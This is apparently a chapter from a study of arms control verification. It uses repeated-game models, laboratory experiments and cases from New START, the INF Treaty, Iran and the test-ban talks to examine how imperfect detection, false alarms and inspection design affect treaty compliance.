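The whaling nations that suspected the Soviet Union of cheating stayed in the convention and kept hunting alongside the Soviets. Their conduct doesn't fit the claim that weak verification erodes cooperation, but it is only one case. Weak verification may lead states to cheat more because they expect to get away with it. It may also lead honest states to give up on an agreement, even one that nobody has broken, because they can't tell whether their partners are complying. The detection thresholds worked out earlier address only the first problem, and the harsh responses that discourage cheating make the second more likely.

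### Price wars that nobody started

Green and Porter (1984), in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, modelled this problem for cartels. Several firms agree to hold down their output to keep prices high, and no court will enforce the deal. Each firm sees the market price but not what its rivals have produced. A low price may mean a rival has cheated, or only that customers bought less that month.

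The firms hold down their output as long as the price stays above an agreed level. If it falls below that level, they all return to ordinary competition for a fixed time and then try again. *Collusion and Price Rigidity* (Athey, Bagwell and Sanchirico, 2002) explains that no firm in the model ever cheats, so the price wars follow unexpectedly low demand. Every firm could work out that its rivals had not cheated. But if the firms excused low prices for that reason, each could overproduce and blame weak demand. Similarly, two states that kept to a missile cap could end up rearming over a blurred photograph, because routinely ignoring such photographs would invite cheating.

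Real cartels may also suffer from cheating. Most of the empirical work concerns the Joint Executive Committee, an American railway cartel of the 1880s. According to *Collusion as Public Monitoring Becomes Noisy* (Aoyagi and Fréchette, 2009), Glenn Ellison found that the cartel's members colluded more successfully than earlier estimates had suggested. He also found signs of secret price cutting, which the model doesn't predict, and punishments too weak to deter it.

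### What false alarms do to the threshold

The detection formula for the grim trigger assumed that B never mistakes compliance for a violation. Suppose instead that B sees an alarm with probability p in a year when A violates and q in a year when A complies. Any alarm ends cooperation for good. To keep the algebra short, we assume that only A's conduct is in doubt.

Each year of the agreement is worth R − P more to A than a year without it. An honest year passes without an alarm with probability 1 − q, so A discounts the next year's gain by δ(1 − q) instead of δ. The agreement is therefore worth

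V = (R − P)/(1 − δ(1 − q))

to A while it is in force. If A violates, it gains T − R at once and raises the chance of an alarm from q to p. The extra risk costs it δ(p − q)V on average, so it complies if

T − R ≤ δ(p − q)(R − P)/(1 − δ(1 − q)).

With the usual payoffs, δ at 0.9 and p at 0.3, the agreement holds if there are no false alarms. It is worth 20 to A, and a violation would gain A 2 but lose it 5.4 on average. If false alarms occur with probability q = 0.1, the agreement is worth only 10.5, because it probably won't last as long. Cheating also raises the risk of losing it by only 20 percentage points, instead of 30. The expected loss falls to 1.9, so A cheats, even though B detects real violations as often as before. False alarms can therefore end an agreement that both sides are keeping, and they also weaken the incentive to keep it.

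| False alarms per honest year | Average life of an honest agreement | Its worth to A | Lowest p at which A complies |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | unlimited | 20 | 11% |
| 2% | 50 years | 16.9 | 15% |
| 5% | 20 years | 13.8 | 21% |
| 10% | 10 years | 10.5 | 31% |
| 20% | 5 years | 7.1 | 51% |

For these payoffs the condition simplifies to p ≥ (1 − δ)/δ + 2q, so each extra percentage point of false alarms requires two more points of detection. Patience can only partly make up for poor detection, because p must be at least 2q however patient the government is. If p is 0.3 and q is 0.16, for example, A will cheat at any δ.

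In most treaties neither side can be sure the other is complying, so either can raise a false alarm. If each side independently mistakes compliance for a violation in one year out of ten, 19 per cent of the years in which both comply will produce at least one false alarm.

### Forgiveness and its price

Tit for tat punishes for only one round, but it works badly when players make mistakes. Jonathan Bendor studied reciprocity under imperfect monitoring in *In Good Times and Bad* (1987). As a simple example, suppose A and B both play tit for tat, and each misreads the other's last move one year in ten, whether that move was compliance or a violation. When A mistakes compliance for a violation, it retaliates. B retaliates in turn, and they alternate violations until another mistake either restores cooperation or leads both to violate at once. In the long run they spend a quarter of their time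 in each of the game's four outcomes and average 2.25 a year instead of 3. A lower error rate delays the decline but doesn't change the long-run average.

Governments can do better by limiting the punishment. Suppose B discovers half of all violations and has a false alarm in one honest year out of ten. After any alarm, both sides suspend the agreement for a fixed number of years, then resume it. A gains 2 by violating, and δ is 0.9.

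| Length of suspension | Average cost of a violation to A | Discounted yearly average for honest states |
|---|---|---|
| 4 years | 1.9 | none, because A cheats |
| 5 years | 2.2 | 2.46 |
| 10 years | 3.0 | 2.26 |
| For ever | 3.8 | 2.05 |

A five-year suspension deters A and leaves both states much better off than a permanent one would, but if the suspension lasts only four years, A gains by cheating. At p = 0.3, even a permanent suspension fails to deter A, so a temporary one would fail too.

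George Downs and David Rocke drew a similar conclusion about trade treaties in *Optimal Imperfection?* (1995). Domestic pressure for protection is sometimes too strong for governments to resist. Penalties should therefore be heavy enough to prevent most violations but light enough for the treaty to survive the rest.

B can also be lenient and ignore a single alarm. Suppose it adds a second, equally good check each year and acts only if both raise an alarm. If the errors are independent, B acts on 25 per cent of real violations but only 1 per cent of honest years. Even with permanent punishment, A complies, and honest states average 2.83. But if each check catches only 30 per cent of violations, both raise an alarm for only 9 per cent, and A cheats. The second check must also be able to fail separately from the first. For example, a second photograph from the same satellite may repeat an error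 in the first.

Soldiers in the First World War seem to have tolerated some enemy attacks while keeping track of them. Commanders sometimes ordered raids to revive their troops' aggression, and the other side couldn't tell whether an attack was ordered or opportunistic. *Cooperation Dynamics in Repeated Games of Adverse Selection* (Escobar and Llanes, 2016) models a partner who tolerates a certain number of hostile acts but remembers them, and punishes once the record looks too bad to be innocent. It also presents some evidence that soldiers did count the attacks they received. The soldiers were unsure of the motive for an attack, so the example is closer to the accident defence discussed earlier than to a hidden violation.

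The economists Drew Fudenberg, David Levine and Eric Maskin proved in 1994 that a version of the folk theorem holds when players see only an imperfect public signal. If the signal gives enough statistical evidence about who deviated, sufficiently patient players can come close to full cooperation. The limit on patience in the table above is consistent with this result, because it comes from a punishment that hurts both sides equally. If the evidence points to A, B could instead receive a larger quota for some years at A's expense, and the alarm would waste much less. The theorem shows that such arrangements exist, but not that governments would find them or that a government would accept a smaller quota on evidence it disputes.

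### Noise in the laboratory

Unlike historians, laboratory experimenters can set the quality of the monitoring and see every move. Aoyagi and Fréchette had 240 students at Ohio State University play a repeated prisoner's dilemma in pairs, with a 90 per cent chance after each round that the game would continue. In most versions the players didn't see each other's choices. They saw a number that averaged 20 if both had cooperated, 18 if one had and 16 if neither had, with a random error whose typical size varied between versions.

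The table gives the players' earnings on a scale where 0 per cent is what they would earn if both always defected and 100 per cent is what they would earn if both always cooperated. The last column gives the most they could earn in an equilibrium that treats both players alike.

| What players learned about their partner | Earnings | Theoretical maximum |
|---|---|---|
| The exact choice | 85% | 100% |
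| Signal with low noise | 77% | 95% |
| Signal with medium noise | 70% | 49% |
| Signal with high noise | 47% | 0% |
| Nothing | 27% | 0% |
| The exact choice, but with a new partner each round | 42% | 0% |

Better information led to more cooperation. Players in every version earned about the same at first, but a gap had opened by the third game. Players with fairly good information learned to cooperate more, while those with poor information or none learned to cooperate less.

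But cooperation declined more gradually than the theory predicts. In the medium-noise version, the error had a standard deviation of 5.7, almost three times the difference that one player's defection made to the signal. The players still earned 70 per cent of the possible gain. Most cooperated if the latest signal was above some level and defected if it was below, so unlike players using the grim trigger, they could resume cooperation as soon as the signal improved. The experiment can't separate the two kinds of erosion, because more noise both hid defections and made cooperators look like defectors.

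Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber, in *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, studied accidents instead of misreadings. The computer sometimes reversed a player's intended move, one time in eight in the main versions. The 384 subjects, at Harvard, could see what their partner had done but not whether the partner had intended it. They cooperated 49 to 61 per cent of the time when the benefits of cooperation were large enough to support it in equilibrium, and 32 per cent of the time when the benefits were too small.

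For the version with the largest benefits, they also varied the error rate. Subjects cooperated 78 per cent of the time with no errors and 82 per cent with an error in one move out of sixteen, but cooperation fell to 59 per cent with an error in one out of eight. Subjects adapted to errors by becoming more lenient. In the noisy games that could support cooperation, they went on cooperating after a partner's first defection 63 to 77 per cent of the time, compared with 13 to 42 per cent in similar games without errors. Many punished only after two defections in a row, and such strategies earned more than uncooperative ones. Even so, a substantial minority seem to have defected throughout. FORRT's *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, an entry in an atlas of replications, records one attempt to repeat the study, which succeeded.

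Each side of a treaty often has its own intelligence sources and doesn't know what the other has seen. *The Impact of Monitoring in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Aoyagi, Bhaskar and Fréchette, 2015) compared three monitoring arrangements among 206 subjects at New York University. In the first, players saw each other's choices exactly. In the other two, each report of a player's choice was wrong one time in ten. Both players saw both reports in the second arrangement, and each saw only the report about the other in the third.

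In the last four games, subjects cooperated 46 per cent of the time with exact information, 58 per cent with shared reports and 46 per cent with private ones. Shared reports, though noisy, thus produced more cooperation than exact information, the opposite of what Aoyagi and Fréchette had found in their experiment. If the players with shared reports had used the grim trigger, they would have kept only 37 per cent of the possible gain. They avoided this loss by being lenient. The most common cooperative strategies were lenient in both noisy versions, but not when players had exact information. The published version, *The Impact of Monitoring in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Aoyagi, Bhaskar and Fréchette, 2019), concludes that these changes in strategy reduce the harm that noise does.

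Leniency makes particular sense when information is private. If A believes that B is cooperating, a bad report about B is probably a mistake, and B doesn't know that A has received it. If A retaliates, B will probably see an unexplained defection and retaliate in turn. Ignoring the report avoids this, but a partner who expects every report to be ignored has no reason to comply. Players with private reports were also less forgiving after a breakdown than those with shared ones. A shared inspection report may therefore be more useful than an equally accurate secret one, because both sides know when a dispute has begun and when it is over.

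Cooperation seems to be much more fragile in groups. Aoyagi and colleagues cite John Duffy and Jack Ochs, who had subjects play a different member of a small group each round, so nobody could see what happened in the other pairs. The subjects failed to sustain cooperation, although in theory they could have. A treaty with many members may be more like this experiment than like a game between two fixed partners.

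The experimenters told their subjects the error rates, whereas governments argue about how reliable the evidence is. The subjects also played for only a few dollars, and none could win outright and end the game by defecting. The experiments show that people can adapt to noise, but they give little guidance on how willing a government would be to excuse a possible threat to its security.

### Tankers: two rules for the same ships

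The best field evidence comes from oil pollution. Tankers used to fill their empty cargo tanks with seawater for balance, then pump it overboard with the leftover oil. Ronald Mitchell (1994), in *Regime Design Matters*, compared two sets of international rules meant to reduce this pollution. One set limited how much oil a ship could discharge per mile and per voyage. The other, adopted in the 1970s, required owners to fit equipment such as separate tanks for ballast water, so that the water never touched the oil.

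Tanker owners often broke the discharge limits, but by the early 1990s they had fitted the equipment on well over 90 per cent of the tankers required to have it. An inspector in port could see whether a ship had separate ballast tanks, whereas an aircraft that spotted an oil slick could rarely prove which ship had left it or how much oil was in it. Cost doesn't explain the difference in compliance, because the equipment was expensive and observing the limits was often cheaper. The character of the states involved doesn't explain it either, because the rules applied to the same industry and largely the same governments.

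This is close to the comparison needed to separate the management view from the enforcement view. It supports the enforcement view but does not isolate the effect of detection. The equipment rules also brought in shipbuilders, insurers and the firms that certify ships, none of which benefited if a tank was missing. Ports could detain a ship that lacked the equipment. Mitchell stressed that the rules made many violations difficult to commit, instead of relying on a penalty afterwards.

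The rules that were easier to check were also less flexible. An equipment rule makes every owner buy the same equipment, while a discharge limit lets each owner find the cheapest way to meet it. Athey and colleagues found a similar trade-off in their model of cartels, where each firm knows only its own costs. Letting the cheapest producer charge less would save money, but firms would then pretend to have low costs. If the firms are patient enough, they often do best to charge one fixed price, whatever their costs, and avoid price wars.

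Weak verification of the discharge limits coincided with many violations, but it did not drive governments out of the oil pollution treaties. They kept the limits and added a rule they could check. Others' cheating gave honest owners little reason to stop complying, except that the cheats had lower costs. In an arms control treaty, an honest state has more reason to leave, because a partner's secret violation can put it in danger.

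### A ban that outlived its largest violation

The Biological Weapons Convention shows that a treaty can keep its members despite weak verification. It has no inspectors. Members are supposed to submit yearly reports on relevant laboratories and activities, but many don't, and nobody routinely checks the reports that arrive. Negotiators spent years on a protocol that would have added inspections, but the United States rejected it in 2001. More than 180 states belong to the convention. They didn't leave even after Russia admitted to the huge Soviet biological weapons programme, and the United States did not restart its own.

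The simplest explanation is that most members don't want germ weapons. The United States had given up its programme before the convention existed, without waiting for the Soviet Union to do the same. Germ weapons are difficult to control on a battlefield, and a state with nuclear weapons has other ways to deter an attack. For such a state the convention is close to a case of Harmony. Even if honest members can't verify their partners' compliance, they have no reason to leave, since they wouldn't build the weapons anyway.

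A dishonest member also has little reason to leave, because staying avoids attention and provides diplomatic cover. The convention's long membership list is therefore weak evidence of how many members comply, and better verification might reduce membership by making it harder for violators to stay. The case is evidence against the claim that weak verification always drives honest states away, but it does not show that they would stay in a weakly verified agreement on weapons that many states want and fear being without.

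### How New START ended

New START, which the United States and Russia signed in 2010, did limit weapons that both sides wanted, allowing each 1,550 deployed strategic nuclear warheads. Each side could carry out up to 18 inspections a year on the other's territory, and the two exchanged data and notified each other when they moved or changed weapons. The treaty has now expired, after three years in which its verification had largely stopped working. The details suggest a cause other than weak verification, although the order of events looks like erosion.

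Inspections under New START stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic, a rare case in which verification weakened for reasons unrelated to the quality of relations. The parties nevertheless extended the treaty in February 2021 for five years, the longest extension it allowed, which suggests that the loss of inspections was not enough to undermine it. They still had satellites and data exchanges, and both probably expected inspections to resume, so the case doesn't show what would have happened without any verification.

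Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022. That August it refused to let New START inspections resume, complaining that Western sanctions prevented its own inspectors from travelling. In February 2023 President Putin suspended Russia's participation in the treaty, citing Western support for Ukraine and objecting to American inspections of bases that Ukraine had attacked. Russia said it would still observe the treaty's limits, but it stopped providing data. The United States reciprocated by withholding its own data, which left both sides knowing less about each other's forces.

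The State Department said it could no longer certify Russia's compliance with the warhead limit, although it did not think Russia had exceeded the limit by much. In September 2025 Putin offered to observe the limits for another year if the United States did the same. The two governments had not agreed on a replacement when the treaty expired on 5 February 2026.

Political conflict therefore better explains both the end of inspections and the failure to replace the treaty. Weak verification came before the conflict only during the pandemic, when it did little visible damage. The United States also wanted a future agreement to include China, whose arsenal was growing, and better inspections in Russia would not have met that demand. Weak verification may still have made matters worse after 2023. An informal promise to stay within the limits is less reassuring when neither side can count the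 other's warheads, and a government that wants to build more can cite the uncertainty as a reason. But no evidence from this case shows that the two sides would have replaced the treaty if inspections had continued.

### An accusation that the sensors couldn't settle

The day after New START expired, an American under-secretary of state, Thomas DiNanno, told the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva that China had secretly carried out a nuclear explosive test on 22 June 2020. He said China had prepared for tests with yields in the hundreds of tons and had muffled the explosions to hide them from seismic monitors. China denied it. American officials had also accused Russia of very small tests since 2019, and in October 2025 President Trump had told the Pentagon to begin testing "on an equal basis" with other countries.

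The 1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty forbids all nuclear explosions. It has never entered into force, but a worldwide network of sensors already monitors for tests. Robert Floyd, who heads the organisation that runs the network, said that it had detected nothing consistent with a nuclear test explosion at the time of the alleged Chinese test, and that it could detect explosions of roughly 500 tonnes of TNT or more. A smaller test could have gone undetected, particularly if China had muffled it, so the lack of a detection is only weak evidence that no test took place.

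When explosions are this small, a treaty can erode in both ways at once. If the accusation is true, China exploited a gap in the monitoring. If it is false, the United States could resume explosive testing in response to a violation that never happened, and other nuclear powers might follow. Outside observers would struggle to tell which is the case. Politics again makes the cause hard to identify. DiNanno made the accusation while arguing for a new agreement that would include China, which gave his government a reason to publicise it however strong or weak the evidence was.

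Under the treaty, members could ask for an inspection of the site of a suspected explosion, which might settle a new dispute of this kind. But they can't do so until the treaty enters into force, and the United States and China are among the states that have to ratify it first.

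## How much detection is enough, and what it costs

How likely inspectors must be to catch a violation depends on what happens to the violator afterwards. Avenhaus (2004), in *Applications of Inspection Games*, describes a simple game in which a state decides once whether to break an agreement, and an inspector either finds the violation or misses it. Compared with compliance, an undetected violation gains the state d and a detected one costs it b. If p is the chance of detection, the state complies when bp ≥ d(1 − p), or

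p ≥ d/(b + d).

In the missile game, A gets 5 instead of 3 if B misses the violation, so d is 2. Suppose that when B finds the violation, it resumes building its own missiles in time to hold A to 1, the payoff when both sides violate. Then b is also 2, and the condition becomes

p ≥ (T − R)/(T − P) = 50%.

In the repeated game at δ = 0.9, an 11 per cent chance of detection was enough to deter A, because discovery lowered A's payoff by 2 in every later year. If discovery lowers the payoff only once, the chance must be at least one half, which is also the lowest δ at which the grim trigger works. In both cases a violator receives a weighted average of 5 and 1. The weights depend on δ under the grim trigger and on the chance of detection in the one-time case.

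The detection rate needed to deter violations depends heavily on the stakes. If T, the payoff from an undetected violation, rises to 9, inspectors must catch 75 per cent of violations. If T stays at its original value but sanctions reduce a caught violator's payoff by a further 4, a 25 per cent chance of detection is enough. If they reduce it by 16, the required chance falls to 10 per cent.

Arms control officials have often complained that such models treat governments as likely cheats. Avenhaus and Morton Canty accept in their chapter *Inspector Leadership* (1996) that inspected parties comply in the vast majority of cases. Avenhaus replies to the complaint that nobody can show that compliance is stable without working out what a state would gain by not complying.

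### Why inspectors randomise

Avenhaus explains random inspection with the example of Munich's trains. If inspectors checked every passenger, everyone would buy a ticket and there would be no fines to collect. If the city employed only one inspector, many people would travel without a ticket. Between these extremes, passengers have no reason to prefer buying a ticket or going without when the chance of a check multiplied by the fine equals the fare. With a fare of 2 and a fine of 40, inspectors should check one passenger in twenty, at random.

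In the model's equilibrium, the fines exactly pay for the checks. But in 1997 Munich's treasurer complained that the inspectors recovered only about half of what they cost. Avenhaus suspects that regular fare dodgers recognised the inspectors and got away before the check, so the inspections were not really random.

Treaty inspectors have the same problem. If B visits on known dates, A can cheat between them. If B becomes confident that A will comply, B is tempted to save money by not inspecting, which gives A a reason to cheat. In equilibrium, B therefore inspects in some years and not others, and A occasionally violates the treaty.

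Wittman (1989), in *Arms Control Verification and Other Games Involving Imperfect Detection*, uses this kind of reasoning to derive the paradox that states will use verification technology less often as it improves. To see how this can happen in the missile game, suppose an inspection lowers B's payoff by 0.05, and catching a violation raises it from 0 to 1. B inspects just often enough to keep A's overall risk of being caught at 50 per cent, and A violates just often enough to make inspecting worthwhile for B.

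| Violations an inspection would catch | Years in which B inspects | A's overall risk if it violates | Years in which A violates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 83% | 50% | 8.3% |
| 80% | 63% | 50% | 6.3% |
| 100% | 50% | 50% | 5% |

Better equipment leads B to inspect less, and a violator is no more likely to be caught than before. But A violates less often. Fewer inspections are therefore poor evidence that verification has weakened, unless the quality of each inspection is also known.

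A treaty may also limit the number of inspections. Von Stengel (2014), in *Recursive Inspection Games*, solves a game in which an inspector has fewer visits than there are periods to cover, and the inspected state can count the visits. Suppose B can inspect A three times in twelve months, and an inspection always reveals a violation committed that month. Suppose also that A would lose as much by being caught as it would gain by violating undetected. B should then inspect in the first month with a probability of 22 per cent. In the second month, the probability should be 24 per cent if B still has three visits left, but 16 per cent if it has used one. B must not use up its visits early, because A can violate safely once they are gone. B can follow this plan without knowing whether it has already missed a violation.

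Von Stengel shows that if B can also bind itself to the random plan, A will comply for as long as any inspections remain. Avenhaus and Canty call this inspector leadership. B announces the odds of an inspection but not the dates, and A must believe that B will keep inspecting even when B expects to find nothing. A treaty that gives each side a yearly quota of short-notice visits helps make this promise believable, although it doesn't oblige either side to use them.

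### Detection in time

Inspectors also have to find a violation in time. *Timely inspection and deterrence* defines the critical time as the longest delay in detection that still lets an agreement meet its purpose.

The IAEA, which inspects civilian nuclear plants to check that nobody diverts their material to weapons, has long planned its work around two such measures. A significant quantity is roughly enough material for a state to make one bomb. It is 8 kilograms of plutonium, or enough highly enriched uranium to contain 25 kilograms of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains the chain reaction. A timeliness goal is the time within which inspectors should be able to detect the loss of that much. The traditional goal is one month for separated plutonium and highly enriched uranium, which a state could turn into bomb parts within weeks. It is three months for spent reactor fuel, from which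 the state would first have to extract the plutonium, and a year for low-enriched uranium, which needs further enrichment.

Avenhaus's model of interim inspections shows how earlier detection lowers the penalty needed to deter a violation. It assumes that a thorough inspection at the end of each year always reveals a violation, and that the violator's gain grows steadily until detection, reaching d after a full year. Without an interim visit, only a penalty of at least d deters a violation that starts in January. One mid-year visit that never misses a violation reduces the longest time a violation can go undetected to six months, and halves the penalty needed. If the visit misses half of all violations, the best time for it is after four months, and the penalty must be two-thirds of d. These figures leave out false alarms, which add to the burden of each extra visit on both sides.

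Before 1991 the IAEA applied its goals mostly to material that governments had declared. Iraq's secret programme showed how little this approach revealed about undeclared plants. In 1992 the agency's board reaffirmed its right to demand special inspections at undeclared places, and asked governments to provide the designs of new plants as soon as they decided to build them. In 1997 the board approved the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors more information, access to more sites at short notice, and the right to take samples that can reveal traces of secret work. But the protocol binds only states that accept it.

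### After detection

Fred Iklé (1960), in *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements*, a study for RAND, argued that the risk of detection won't deter a government unless it fears consequences that outweigh its gains. He took this further the next year in "After Detection—What?". Iklé wrote that a government may cheat even when it expects to be caught, if it thinks it can "discourage, circumvent, or absorb our reaction". Roberts (2001) reassesses the article in *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"*.

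Iklé distinguished restorative measures, which bring back the military situation that would have existed without the agreement, from punitive ones, which go further. He thought restoration a weak deterrent because a violator might reason "heads you lose, tails we're even". Whether he was right depends on how much the violator values the agreement. In the missile game, restoration returns A's payoff to 1. If A values the cap at 3, it loses enough from restoration that a 50 per cent chance of detection deters it. If A values the cap at only 1.2, it has little to lose, and B must catch 95 per cent of violations. If A values it at 1 or less, even certain detection gives it no positive reason to comply.

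Punishment could fill this gap, but Iklé recognised that the injured state would have to make a "double sacrifice", spending more on defence and risking a faster arms race. It might also hesitate to endanger other policies that seemed more important, as Western governments did when they learned of the Soviet germ weapons programme. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank critical of arms control, similarly argues that US officials are reluctant to act on violations because they want to protect the negotiating process, and that they keep observing agreements long after their opponents have stopped.

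Roberts saw some reasons for more optimism. By 2001 the United States had joined more than thirty arms control measures, and many had standing bodies to deal with suspected violations. The American negotiator Robert Gallucci credited sanctions with helping to change North Korea's decisions during the nuclear crisis of the 1990s, although North Korea tested a bomb in 2006. Roberts also pointed out that in a treaty with many members, most violations threaten only a few of them, a problem that Iklé, who wrote mainly about two superpowers, had not faced. Arab states showed little interest in North Korea's violations, and East Asian states showed little in Iraq's.

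### A forbidden missile

The dispute over the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty fits Iklé's argument closely. The treaty, signed in 1987, banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. The two sides destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles, and the inspections ended on schedule in 2001.

American intelligence later concluded that Russia had begun testing a forbidden cruise missile, the 9M729, in the late 2000s. By the American account, Russia fired it over long distances from a fixed launcher and over short distances from a mobile one. The treaty allowed either kind of test for certain missiles, but together the tests showed that this missile could fly a forbidden distance from a mobile launcher. Russia said the range was under 500 kilometres, and accused the United States of breaking the treaty with its missile defence launchers in eastern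 Europe.

If the American account is right, the United States detected the violation without inspectors and several years before Russia deployed the missile. But it did not accuse Russia publicly until 2014, and it spent the following years on talks and on sanctions against two Russian companies. Russia was deploying the missile by 2017. The United States left the treaty in August 2019 and tested its own ground-launched cruise missile that month.

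Leaving was a restorative measure, but Russia probably did not fear it much. President Putin had complained in 2007 that the treaty denied Russia missiles that some of its neighbours were free to build. In the missile game's terms, Russia seems to have valued the agreement little more than having no agreement, so a threat to end it could not deter much at any p. The United States had its own reasons for leaving, since China was building many such missiles and was not bound by the treaty. It is hard to know whether a quicker and harsher response would have changed Russia's mind.

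### Iran: from exposure to lost inspections

Iran's case at first gives Iklé's argument more support. In 2002 an exiled opposition group exposed secret Iranian nuclear work. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) explains that the IAEA cannot punish a state itself, but can report it to the UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions. The IAEA reported Iran, and years of sanctions and negotiation followed. In 2015 Iran accepted limits on its programme and extensive inspections in exchange for relief from sanctions. Discovery had led to a response that changed Iran's behaviour, although it took thirteen years.

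In 2018 the United States withdrew from the Iran nuclear deal, arguing that its limits were too weak and that it ignored Iran's missiles and regional conduct. It reimposed sanctions while the IAEA was still reporting that Iran complied with the nuclear limits. Iran kept to the limits for a time and then gradually stopped. Sanctions imposed whether or not a state complies weaken its incentive to comply, as false alarms do.

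In June 2025 Israel and then the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites, and the IAEA withdrew its inspectors. By that November they were back at several undamaged sites, according to Qazinform's *IAEA reports progress as inspectors resume work in Iran*. A second war began in February 2026. Inspectors visited the Bushehr power station in September 2026, but as of November they had no access to any other facility, Arab News reported in *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections*. The IAEA's board also referred Iran to the Security Council that September, for the first time in twenty years.

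When the bombing began, Iran held an estimated 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, containing about 265 kilograms of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities. The goal is to detect any diversion of such material within a month, but by November 2026 inspectors had been unable to check it for seventeen months. The IAEA said it could not rule out that Iran had diverted some of its declared material. Libnanews' *Iran* (2026) rightly cautions that this failure of monitoring is not evidence of diversion.

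Inspectors also don't know the exact location of an enrichment plant at Isfahan. Weiss (2026) reports in *IAEA unable to verify Iran's uranium stockpile after losing access* that Iran declared the plant on 12 June 2025 and inspectors planned to visit on 13 June, the day the bombing started.

Bombing is a far heavier penalty than sanctions, and other governments may take it as a warning. But in Iran it also ended most of the inspections that could have shown what remained and whether Iran was using it. The Security Council was divided in its response. When the IAEA's head, Rafael Grossi, briefed the council that autumn, Russia and China voted against even adopting the agenda, according to Yeni Şafak's *IAEA urges Iran to grant nuclear inspectors immediate access*.

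Less than a week after the American strikes in 2025, Iran's foreign minister accused Grossi of "malign intent" for asking to see the damaged sites, Radio Farda reported in *آژانس* (Persian for "The Agency"). An inspector's findings at a bombed site would also show the attackers what they had missed, so a government could have reason to refuse him even if it had diverted nothing.

### When inspection exposes too much

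Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that most arms races never end in a treaty because inspections can make a state easier to attack. Inspectors who confirm that a base has no forbidden weapons may also learn how to attack it. Fear of cheating alone cannot explain the lack of treaties, they argue, because a state could remove that fear by opening its territory to inspectors. An agreement must give enough access to show compliance without giving the other side a dangerous military advantage, and sometimes no level of access does both.

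A simplified version of their model shows how the two requirements can conflict. Suppose a deal would leave two states 4 better off in total than an arms race. In any round, A can spend 0.5 on a secret attempt to arm, with a 20 per cent chance of success by the next round. Success would be worth 15 more to A than the arms race. At δ = 0.9, the attempt is worth 0.9 × 0.2 × 15 − 0.5, or 2.2. A's share of the 4 is its reward for complying. A loses that share if B notices the attempt or if the attempt succeeds, since success produces weapons that B can see.

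| Chance that B notices a failed attempt | Reward A needs to comply | What remains for B |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 5.6 | nothing, because the deal yields only 4 |
| 50% | 4.1 | nothing |
| 70% | 3.2 | 0.8 |
| 90% | 2.7 | 1.3 |

If B has only its satellites and notices 30 per cent of attempts, no division of the 4 will stop A from cheating. Inspectors who raise the chance of detection to 70 per cent make such a division possible, with 0.8 left for B. But the inspectors may also learn where A's air defences are weak. If using this knowledge in an attack would leave B more than 0.8 better off than the arms race would, B would attack. A can foresee this, so it won't let the inspectors in.

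Coe and Vaynman find the trade-off in three periods that account for almost 40 per cent of the world's arming over two centuries. Between the world wars, France wanted inspections to make sure that Germany stayed weaker, while Britain resisted them because they might reveal its own weaknesses. The powers agreed to limit their largest warships, which Coe and Vaynman say spies could count reliably. That claim may be too strong, since the United States missed many Japanese violations of the naval limits. During the Cold War, most agreements covered weapons that each superpower could monitor from outside, and the superpowers accepted inspections only in the few cases where inspections would reveal little else.

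A government's fear of spying is hard to tell from a wish to hide violations, because both lead it to refuse inspectors. The Soviet whaling delegates who resisted foreign observers had many violations to hide. Iraq after the Gulf War is better evidence of a fear of spying. Coe and Vaynman argue that Saddam Hussein obstructed the most intrusive inspections because he expected the United States to use them to help overthrow him. The invaders found no stockpiles of banned weapons in 2003, so a wish to hide such weapons is a poor explanation for his later obstruction.

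### Missiles in silos, germs in fermenters

How much an inspector has to see depends partly on the technology. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe ask why some technologies are easier to limit by treaty than others, even though almost all have both civilian and military uses. They compare technologies by how easily an outsider can tell military from civilian use, and by how deeply each technology is built into the economy and the armed forces.

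*Proving the Negative* (Daley 2026) illustrates the argument with two extremes. Missiles in fixed silos are large, stationary and easy to recognize, so a satellite can count them without seeing inside a factory. A fermenter can produce beer, vaccines or biological weapons, and an inspector may have to enter a plant full of commercial secrets to find out which. Inspectors need more access when peaceful and military uses are harder to tell apart, and they could expose more secrets when the technology is more integrated with legitimate industry.

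This helps explain why the Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors. Wasil and colleagues note that the United States rejected a proposed verification scheme partly to protect proprietary information. Daley adds that disputes over biodefence and export controls hindered the talks, so the technology made agreement harder but was not the only obstacle.

### Three inspections or seven

In early 1963, during the talks on banning all nuclear tests, Khrushchev offered three inspections a year on Soviet soil and the United States asked for seven. Seismologists could not always tell a small underground explosion from an earthquake, so inspectors would visit the sites of suspicious tremors. Each number was a political judgement about how much uncertainty a government could accept, and Daley writes that neither came from a technical expert.

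Suppose that inspectors choose sites at random, and that a visit always reveals whether the tremor was a test. The chance of catching a violator in a given year is then:

| Suspicious tremors | Secret tests among them | Three inspections | Seven inspections |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 3% | 7% |
| 100 | 5 | 14% | 31% |
| 20 | 1 | 15% | 35% |
| 20 | 5 | 60% | 92% |

The invented numbers of tremors and tests matter at least as much as the number of inspections the two governments argued over. If deterrence requires a 50 per cent chance of detection, seven inspections are no better than three in any of the four cases, because in each case both numbers fall short or both are enough. If a heavier penalty lowered the requirement to 25 per cent, seven inspections would deter violations in the second and third cases, but three would not. The American arms control agency had hired game theorists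 to work on such problems. They could calculate how best to use a given number of inspections, but the number needed also depended on how many tests a violator would want and how severely the United States would retaliate, which governments had to judge.

Nancy Gallagher's history of nuclear verification, which Daley summarises, shows how domestic politics can shape judgements about how much detection is enough. A state can muffle an underground nuclear test by conducting it in a large cavity. How much this mattered in practice depended on disputed assumptions about the rock, the digging and the other traces a cheat would leave. Opponents of a test ban chose the assumptions most favourable to a cheat and argued that any remaining chance of evasion ruled out a treaty. Supporters emphasised how difficult the method was and what a state would risk by trying it. Technical evidence limited what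 either side could plausibly claim, but it didn't determine how much risk was acceptable.

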